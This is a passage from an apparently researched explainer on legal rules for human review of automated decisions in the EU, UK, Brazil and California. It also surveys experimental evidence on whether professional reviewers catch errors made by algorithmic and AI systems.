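Article 22 therefore permits decisions made without a human, provided that a human can intervene afterwards. The instant refusal could be lawful if an officer can reopen it on request. The refusal that nobody can change once it is in the case system could not be lawful under any of the exceptions, because no one could give the tenant the human intervention she is entitled to.

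### When a person's involvement counts

Under the 2018 guidelines, human involvement must also be more than a token gesture to take a decision outside Article 22. The person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. This is the test of meaningful human involvement, a phrase that is not in Article 22 but has become so standard that Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, includes it in the definition of an automated decision.

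The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a test of this kind in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious activity, that a specialist team then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted this account of the process in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and the drivers had had no chance to give the employees their side. The court found insufficient evidence that the employees' role was much more than symbolic and treated the deactivations of several drivers as solely automated decisions.

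Uber's staff may have investigated carefully, and the ruling does not establish that they were rubber-stamping the software's decisions. But the GDPR requires organisations to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, and a description of a procedure was not enough. An employer that wants to rely on human review needs records of what its reviewers looked at and how often they disagreed with the software.

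Regulators have since taken up the same issue. The Dutch data protection authority (DPA) fined Uber for breaching Article 22 and for telling people too little about profiling, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Uber's €825 Million GDPR Fine* (Duman, 2026) describes the offence as deactivating drivers automatically without human review. In 2027, national authorities will jointly examine automated decisions in recruitment. As an example of the problem, Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* describes a recruiter who can reject a candidate in one click but rarely has a reason to disagree with the algorithm.

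### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

In all of these cases, one organisation both runs the software and makes the decision. But in lending, a credit agency often calculates a score and a bank decides what to do with it. SCHUFA, one such agency, predicts how likely a person is to repay a loan by assigning them to a group of people with similar characteristics and looking at how that group behaved.

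A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the judgment as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held about her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse declined to act, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

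The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumers a loan in almost all cases when their score was too low, so the score itself already affected applicants significantly.

The Court reasoned mainly that the opposite answer would leave a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal were a decision, SCHUFA's scoring would be mere preparation and would escape Article 22. The applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because it would have made no decision. The bank would have a duty to explain, but it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

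This makes it much harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end. If the score has practically settled the matter before the file reaches the bank's loan officer, it still counts as an automated decision. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court used the same reasoning two weeks later in a case about a program that estimated job-seekers' chances of finding work. Advisers at the public employment service made the final decisions about support, but the court held that the estimate could be an automated decision if it largely determined those decisions.

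In SCHUFA, the Court did not specify how much a bank must rely on a score to draw "strongly" on it. The Court gave no percentage, and "in almost all cases" was a finding about German banks, not a threshold. As with the Durham police tool, a high rate of agreement would not settle the matter, because a bank whose officers study the payslips and independently reach the same conclusion as the score could argue that it does not draw strongly on the score. The judgment also provides little guidance on human review inside the credit agency, because the question put to the Court rested on the assumption that the scoring was automated.

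The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal, because SCHUFA could still rely on one of the exceptions. Germany had a law on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was good enough, partly because it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the person can find out

When Article 22 applies, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the CJEU explained what this means in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because the agency had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough.

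The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data to reach its result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it cannot simply refuse, as SCHUFA had, but must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

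Wery (2025) justifies such a right in *Décision automatisée* on the grounds that people can check a fully automated decision only if they understand the logic behind it. If the council's letter said, "You would have qualified if your income in March had been £900 lower," the tenant would see at once that the program had counted her one-off back payment as regular income, and she would know what to tell an officer. With only a score, she could contest the decision but would have to guess what the mistake was.

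### Article 14: the power to step in

*EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes the AI Act as a product safety regulation, whereas the GDPR directly gives people rights. Article 14 of the Act is therefore mainly about how developers build a system, before anyone receives a refusal. It covers only "high-risk" systems, which include many that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits. The EU has postponed the obligations for these uses to December 2027.

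Many simple automated systems fall outside the AI Act, because it applies only to software that infers from its input how to generate an output. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. The council's program probably does not meet it, because it applies thresholds that people wrote. Article 22 has no such limit, so the tenant would have her GDPR rights even if the AI Act does not cover the program.

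Under Article 14, the developer must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it, and detect malfunctions and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
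- intervene in its operation, or bring it safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the operator to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The two articles cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. Neither mentions the overseer's intentions, so the racist who oversees university admissions could satisfy every item on the list.

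Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, calls this a capability standard because the law requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. He argues that this makes the standard hard to enforce. A regulator can confirm that a bank appointed an overseer and sent them on a course, but this is poor evidence that the overseer could recognise and overturn a wrong output.

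Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a street camera against a watchlist. The operator may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified it separately. However, EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

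### Adding a person does not remove the duties

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a company cannot avoid the high-risk rules by having an employee approve each output. The draft classifies a system by its intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. A credit-scoring system does not become low-risk because a loan officer has the final say, even if the officer has full power to ignore the score. The draft is therefore stricter than Bauer's reading, in which it blocks this approach where the employee cannot in fact overturn the output.

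The officer's role matters only indirectly, through an exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions. A developer can claim it for a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves a person's finished work, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for an assessment. The draft guidelines interpret these categories narrowly. A tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions may count as preparatory, but one that recommends a refusal does not, because a specific recommendation plays a decisive role. A system that compares an officer's completed decisions with earlier ones can qualify only if nobody changes a decision because of its output without "proper" review, which the Commission defines as meaningful and comprehensive.

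The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or economic situation. That excludes most credit scoring. Developers also cannot qualify by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess the modules together if their joint output influenced the decision. This guidance is still a draft, and even the final version will not bind the CJEU.

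A bank that gives a competent officer real influence over each loan can take its decisions outside Article 22, but that same officer is one of the things it needs to comply with the AI Act.

### One loan refusal under both tests

Suppose a woman in an EU country asks her bank for a €10,000 loan once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply. The bank's own AI system gives her a low score, and the bank refuses the loan. The legal position depends on what happened between the score and the refusal.

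| What the bank does with a low score | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses at once, and nobody can stop or reverse it | Applies, and no exception helps, because she cannot obtain human intervention | Fails |
| Software refuses at once, but trained staff monitor it and can stop it or reverse a refusal | Applies, so the bank needs an exception and must offer her human intervention | Can pass |
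| An officer signs each refusal without looking beyond the score | Applies, because the signature is a token gesture | Can pass, if the officer has the information, training and power to overrule the score |
| An officer weighs her whole file, but nobody can halt the scoring system when it malfunctions | Probably does not apply | Probably fails |

The results of the tests differ most clearly in the second and fourth rows. In the second, nobody took part in refusing her, although somebody could have stepped in. In the fourth, a person took part, but the system lacks a control that Article 14 requires.

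Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, and argue that Article 14 requires something structurally different, a person who can correct the process from outside. The third row complicates this, because by their definition even an officer who rubber-stamps every decision is in the loop. Under the 2018 guidelines, which are stricter, a person who approves everything does not count. Article 14 is more lenient, at least for the developer, because it concerns what the officer is able to do. Even if the developer supplies clear explanations and a working override, the officer may still ignore both.

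The relationship between the two laws is not settled. *A view from Brussels*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported in mid-2026 that the Commission and the EDPB were preparing joint guidelines on how the laws relate.

The woman's position is more awkward if the score comes from an outside agency. Under SCHUFA, the agency has made an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on its score, so she can ask the agency for an explanation and a human review of the score. The Commission's draft treats an agency that runs such a system as its operator even when a bank uses the result, which suggests the person with the Article 14 override would also work at the agency. That person can correct her score but cannot lend her the €10,000, and the bank's loan officer, who can, may not know why her score is low.

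## Have legal requirements for human involvement been loosened?

Brazil and the United Kingdom have loosened their legal requirements for human involvement in automated decisions, and California narrowed its rules before adopting them. The EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for human oversight. As of December 2026, it has not changed Article 22 of the GDPR, although the European Commission proposed changing it in 2025.

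Brazil, the UK and California changed different protections. Brazil no longer requires a person to carry out the review when someone challenges an automated decision. The UK kept human review but dropped most of the conditions that an organisation had to meet before making decisions without human involvement. California changed which decisions count as automated.

### Brazil: a right to review, but not by a person

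Brazil adopted its general data protection law, the LGPD, in August 2018. Article 20 let people request a review "by a natural person" of decisions that affected their interests and were based solely on automated processing, including decisions that profiled them as workers, consumers or borrowers. In December 2018, President Michel Temer deleted the words "by a natural person" through a provisional measure, a kind of decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. Congress tried to restore human review in 2019 with a milder provision that would have let the data protection authority adjust the requirement according to an organisation's size and the amount of data it processed. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph in July 2019, and Congress did not override the veto.

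Bolsonaro's reasons were mainly economic. He argued that compulsory human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially start-ups', and would reduce the supply of credit by interfering with the analysis of credit risk.

A Brazilian bank may therefore use one program to refuse a loan and another to review the decision if the customer asks. If the first program wrongly counted a one-off payment as regular income, and the second applies the same rule to the same data, it will repeat the mistake. An automated review that accepted new documents might correct it. The customer can still ask for the criteria and procedures behind the decision, and if the bank withholds them as trade secrets, the authority may audit the system for discrimination.

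Brazil removed the requirement for a human reviewer from Article 20 before the article took effect in September 2020. No Brazilian company ever had to provide one under the article, so nobody can compare how reviews worked before and after the change.

### The UK: permission with safeguards

After leaving the EU, the UK kept Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR, with the same three exceptions (contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent). In 2021, a government taskforce recommended abolishing the article. Parliament instead replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. These have applied since February 2026.

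An organisation no longer needs one of those three justifications for most decisions. It needs only a lawful basis for using the person's data, as for any other use. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. It also bars solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies.

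Under the old rules, an employer with only 60 applications for a job would have struggled to argue that it needed software to sift them. Now it may let software reject 50 of them, provided the software uses no sensitive data and the employer has an ordinary justification, such as a legitimate interest that the applicants' own interests do not outweigh.

The council in the housing benefit example gains less because benefit claims often involve disability or illness. If the program uses health data, the council needs either the tenant's explicit consent or both legal authority for the decision and a substantial public interest. If the claim involves no sensitive data, the council may make the instant refusal without a law that specifically authorises automated decisions.

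Under Article 22C, an organisation that makes a significant decision by machine alone must tell the person affected and offer the same safeguards as the GDPR, including human intervention. A refusal that nobody can reopen would therefore still be unlawful.

Article 22A makes "meaningful human involvement" a statutory test. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. That leaves room for an argument like the CJEU's in SCHUFA, but that judgment does not bind UK courts because it came after the UK left the EU.

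The Act does not specify what a reviewer must do, but the Information Commissioner's Office, then the UK's data protection regulator, had already addressed this in its guidance on AI. Its standard is close to that of the EU's 2018 guidelines, but reviewers should also weigh up each recommendation and consider additional factors. An officer with 84 seconds for each refusal could hardly do all of this.

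This interpretation could change without a new Act. Under Article 22D, a minister can decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether particular arrangements count as meaningful human involvement. A government could use this power to rule out quick sign-offs or to accept them.

### California: a narrower definition

California's privacy agency began formal rulemaking on automated decision-making technology in November 2024. Its draft covered technology that made a decision, replaced a human decision or "substantially" facilitated one. The last category included technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision.

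The final rules, which the state approved in September 2025, cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They apply to a business if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

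Suppose a loan officer in Los Angeles reads an applicant's whole file but gives most weight to an automated score. The draft would have covered this decision, but the final rules do not if the officer meets the three conditions. If the officer merely signs what the software proposes, the rules apply, and the lender must notify the applicant before using the technology, explain the decision on request, and generally let the applicant opt out. The lender need not offer the opt-out if applicants can appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the result.

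The agency also dropped draft provisions on profiling for behavioural advertising. But California had no comparable rules before, so companies gained no new freedom. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply, and the rules do not apply to government agencies. The final test for human involvement is close to the European one in the 2018 guidelines on Article 22, and it has the advantage of stating in binding rules what a reviewer must do.

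### The EU's proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One amendment would have turned Article 22 from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a permission to make them under certain conditions. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) carries the Commission's wording. (The Council is where the governments of the member states negotiate EU laws, under a presidency that rotates every six months.)

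| | Article 22 now | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Council drafts, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | People have a right not to be subject to solely automated significant decisions | Organisations may make such decisions, but only in three situations | As now |
| The exceptions or situations | Contract, legal authorisation, explicit consent | The same | The same |
| When the contract ground applies | When the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract, which regulators interpret narrowly | Even if a person could have made the decision | As in the proposal, but explained in a recital |

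The new basic rule would have changed less than its wording suggests. The CJEU already treats the present right as a prohibition with exceptions, and allowing automated decisions "only" in the same three situations would prohibit the same decisions.

The change to the contract ground would have mattered more. Today, a bank with plenty of loan officers finds it hard to argue that it needs a machine to decide alone, so it may have to ask its customers for explicit consent. Under the proposal, having those officers would not have counted against it. The Commission's recital added that if several automated methods were equally effective, the organisation should use the least intrusive, so the bank would have had to compare automated methods only with each other.

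A public benefits office would have gained almost nothing, because it does not usually have a contract with claimants. It would still have needed legal authorisation or explicit consent.

The Commission's proposal kept people's right to human intervention, which is in paragraph 3 of the article. But paragraph 3 refers to cases listed in paragraph 2, and the proposal merged paragraph 2 into paragraph 1 without updating the reference. This looks like a mistake that later drafting would have fixed, though it is awkward because the amendment was meant to make the law clearer.

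### How the proposal fared

The data protection authorities wanted the amendment refined but did not reject it. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, which summarises its February 2026 joint opinion with the EDPS, lists the changes to automated decisions among those that need "fine-tuning" and asks for clarification to make them "meaningful and legally sound". By contrast, the EDPB and EDPS strongly urge lawmakers not to adopt a different part of the package, a narrower definition of personal data.

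Other responses were more hostile. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban on automated decisions and make them easier. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, from a network of digital rights groups, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions. Business groups defended the amendment as a useful clarification that an organisation may automate a decision that a person could have made. They also asked lawmakers to go further and keep the article from applying too broadly.

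The member states dropped the new structure early on. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that it appeared to be gone from the Council's text. In April, a presidency note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the latest draft preserved both the prohibition and the "rights-based nature" of Article 22.

The same note shows that the Council kept the easier contract test in its version of recital 38. An organisation relying on the contract ground would not have to show that only a machine could make the decision. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a law but cannot override its articles, so a bank could cite this one in its defence without being sure of winning. The compromise gives banks less certainty than the Commission's text, but it still protects borrowers less than regulators' current narrow reading of "necessary".

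By June, the presidency no longer presented Article 22 as a significant part of the reform. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) lists 17 ways in which the draft would simplify data protection and cookie rules, none of which concerns automated decisions. It also records that neither the article nor the recital had changed since the previous draft. According to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, a group of member states led by Germany had the package taken off the Council's agenda later that month to gain more time. AAVIT, a Czech industry association that had joined more than 30 others in an appeal about the package, welcomed the delay.

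The Council agreed its negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers personal data, AI training, cookies and security incident reporting, but mentions no change to Article 22. The mandate therefore probably keeps the spring compromise, which retains the existing prohibition but eases the contract test in a recital.

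That conclusion is not certain, because the governments reopened other questions over the summer. The June draft had left out a proposed article on using personal data for AI, but *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the October mandate includes one.

The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. Rudl expects one in February 2027, and *Data Privacy Ranking*, from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS, counts more than 1,000 amendments from members of Parliament. Parliament and the Council can start negotiating only once Parliament has a position, and either could still bring back the Commission's wording. The current Article 22 applies until an agreed text takes effect, so a bank that relied on the proposed contract test today would be taking a legal risk.

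### The AI Act: the same duties, later

The EU has enacted its changes to the AI Act. The Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and Cornelißen reports that the new deadlines have been in force since July.

The duties for high-risk systems in areas such as credit, recruitment and public benefits have been delayed by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, have been delayed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to dig.watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, the official reason is that the technical standards, guidance and national authorities that companies need were all running late.

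The delay leaves Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, largely unchanged. But a bank may now run a credit-scoring system until December 2027 without assigning it a trained overseer who can override its scores. The Act would have required one from August 2026. Article 22 of the GDPR still restricts fully automated refusals.

The delay may also have a lasting effect. The AI Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply eventually.) A lender that introduces a scoring system in 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without meeting Article 14. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the start.

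### The arguments over loosening

Supporters of looser rules say companies need legal certainty. A company that misjudges "necessary" or "solely" in Article 22 can face a fine as large as Uber's. This is a good argument for clearer rules, but not for looser ones in particular. Lawmakers could give companies just as much certainty by stating that a machine may not decide alone if a person could reasonably make the decision. California's three conditions for human involvement also make the law clearer without removing the need for a reviewer.

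The argument from cost is harder to assess. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission's package is supposed to save €5 billion by 2029, but that figure covers everything from cookie banners to data breach reporting. In its June note, the Council complains that the proposal came without an impact assessment, so nobody has shown how much of the saving would come from Article 22. The cost of human review is easier to estimate for an individual company. If an officer needs 20 minutes to examine a loan application properly, 30,000 applications a year take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time jobs.

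Many automated decisions also matter little, and requiring a special justification for each may be excessive. Article 22 already excludes trivial decisions, but the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case was about a cheap phone contract. An exemption for small contracts would meet this concern. The UK's change goes much further, because it relaxes the rules according to the kind of data the decision uses rather than what is at stake. An employer can reject someone for a job, or perhaps dismiss them, without using any sensitive data.

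The main argument against the UK's approach is that it relies more on the people affected to find errors. Suppose an employer's software rejects 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly. If one in ten of those 50 asks for human intervention, and the reviewer corrects every such case, five people benefit. A reviewer who checked all 1,000 rejections beforehand and caught half of the errors would help 25. Review on request would help as many only if half of the wrongly rejected applicants asked for it, which seems unlikely when most of them don't know why they were rejected.

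The comparison assumes that the reviewer catches half of the errors. Defenders of the UK's approach can reply that the old Article 22 encouraged employers to add a reviewer mainly so that the article would not apply. If that reviewer approved nearly everything, the 50 applicants gained nothing from the check and lost the right to human intervention that the law gives people subject to fully automated decisions.

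## Do human reviewers catch the errors of automated systems?

Checking every automated rejection is worthwhile only if reviewers catch a good share of the wrong ones. In recent experiments, trained professionals often accepted a machine's wrong answer even when the facts in front of them contradicted it, and they also rejected many right answers. However, staff at one child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania tended to depart from a program's scores when the scores were faulty, and the way the hotline worked suggests what reviewers need to catch errors.

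Most of the experiments are about medicine, where researchers usually know the right answer. Regulators also rely heavily on human review in medicine. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve an AI's output before it takes effect.

### Physicians with a faulty machine

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. In the trial, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI, whose reliability the researchers lowered from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

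At the start, then, the physicians did worse than the machine alone, and they must have rejected its correct answer in at least 9% of cases. At the end, when the machine was always wrong, every correct classification meant that a physician had overruled it. They did this more than half the time, which is much better than rubber-stamping, but they still misclassified the remaining cases.

Few of the physicians realised that the AI had changed. Only six of the 48 said so unprompted, and only 18 did when asked directly. A hospital that relied on its physicians to report a failing AI would have heard from one in eight. The trial tested only one skill in a laboratory, and 38% of the participants were still in training, but the AI failed far more abruptly than most real systems do, which should have made the change easier to notice.

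Language models pose a further difficulty because their wrong answers come with plausible arguments. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers, and could consult or ignore suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

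*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. The patient was a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, and weakness that got worse as the day went on. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, which disrupts the signals between nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead and cited a muscle test that was not in the file.

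The physicians who had access to correct suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who had access to the flawed set scored 73.3%. These averages include the three cases without a planted error, so the drop on the flawed cases alone was probably about twice as large. The flawed suggestions had this effect even though only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped, but it clearly did not fully protect them from being misled.

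Wrong advice can also make reviewers less accurate than they would be with no advice. Bihorac cites a 2023 study in which 457 American clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI, their accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower than when they worked unaided.

The largest drop comes from a 2023 mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion* reviews. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

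| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists left more than half of the errors uncorrected, and all three groups departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions. By the break-even rule, review by the inexperienced group would reduce errors only if the machine was wrong more than half the time, and review by the very experienced group only if it was wrong more than about 28% of the time. Radiologists may do better in a clinic, with a real product and an error rate that the researchers did not choose.

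### Learning from results

A reviewer who cannot tell whether a single answer is wrong might still learn from the results of many answers. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with an invented disease. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as either highly sensitive or not very sensitive to a new drug. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

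The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it, whatever their label. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

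In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its correct rating was zero. But 118 physicians rated it 67.6 on average for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others.

By following the labels, the physicians left themselves with less evidence that the labels were wrong. To see that the drug was useless, they had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but in the second experiment the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. A bank that refuses everyone with a low credit score has a similar problem, because it never finds out which of them would have repaid.

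Vinas and colleagues accept that it may have been reasonable to trust the AI. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease or the patients, and doctors learn to follow tested protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. This justifies their early decisions well, but is less convincing as a defence of the ratings they gave after seeing 60 results.

### Biased advice about jobs and loans

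Discrimination is especially hard to detect one case at a time. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers matched the work histories for quality and used names and club memberships to signal race.

People chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI advice or when the advice favoured no group. When the advice favoured one group, they chose candidates from that group up to 90% of the time. They followed the bias whether it matched common stereotypes or reversed them. Even people who thought the advice was poor were sometimes swayed by it.

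Since the candidates were about equally good, hardly any single choice was clearly a mistake. The discrimination becomes visible only when someone adds up the choices, which a person looking at five résumés cannot do.

For a larger experiment, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). To create realistic applicants, the researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they chose whether to repay borrowed money. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well.

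The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models ignored both attributes. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with one of the AIs, and was paid according to how well a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as others followed the fair one. Working alone, they tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared when they used the fair AI, and they discriminated against women when they used the generic one. The fair AI did not remove their nationality bias.

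Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, these reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following its advice. An auditor who checked only how often they disagreed with the AI would have found plenty of independent judgment. But their disagreements did not cancel out the AI's bias, and partly reflected their own preferences. How often reviewers override a system therefore doesn't prove that their oversight is good or bad.

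### Overruling a machine that is right

Reviewers lose much of the benefit of an accurate system when they reject its correct answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. Physicians who could use a language model scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that may be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis also found that when AI was better than people at a task, people using it tended to do worse than the AI alone.

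Judges in the United States often overrule programs that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges frequently reject recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so introducing the scores widened the racial gap in detention. Some of these overrides may have been sound, because a judge must also weigh things that the score leaves out, but that is a weaker justification for the racial difference.

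Judges catch some mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) mentions a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that other people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly too low.

Police can err the other way, by trusting a system too much. Green reports that officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task affects whether people trust a system too much or too little. Most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a fact to find, such as an aircraft fault or a disease. Most research on the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, concerns forecasts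 of what people will do, where even a good program is bound to make visible mistakes.

### What happens to the reviewer's own skill

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and cause people's skills to decline. Green adds that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

Colonoscopy provides a recent example of lost skill. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* reports on a study of 1,443 procedures that doctors performed without AI. After the doctors had become used to working with AI, their detection rate without it was six percentage points lower than before. The total number of procedures had also risen, so fatigue may explain some of the drop.

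If people lose skill in this way, their reviews become less useful the longer they rely on the machine. A council that tested its benefits officers in the first month of a new program could badly overestimate how many errors they would catch five years later.

### The call screeners of Allegheny County

Workers at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a program that uses county records about a family to produce a risk score from 1 to 20. The program estimates how likely each child is to be removed from the home and how likely someone is to report the family again, and shows the worker the highest score. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

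After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries were wrongly returning zeros, so the program sometimes showed a score based on incomplete information. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the workers saw and the decision they made. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

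*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes this to the workers' freedom to decide and their access to the correct records. For example, if the program had missed a family's earlier contact with child welfare services, a worker could find it in the file. The workers also had the details of the call, and they sometimes investigated cases that the program scored as low risk.

This is better evidence about real work than a laboratory task would give, because the workers did not know that their response to the fault would later be studied. But most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the researchers judged the workers against the score that the program should have shown. The study is therefore evidence that people can notice missing data, but it does not show whether they could tell when a properly working program had misjudged a family.

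### What reviewers need

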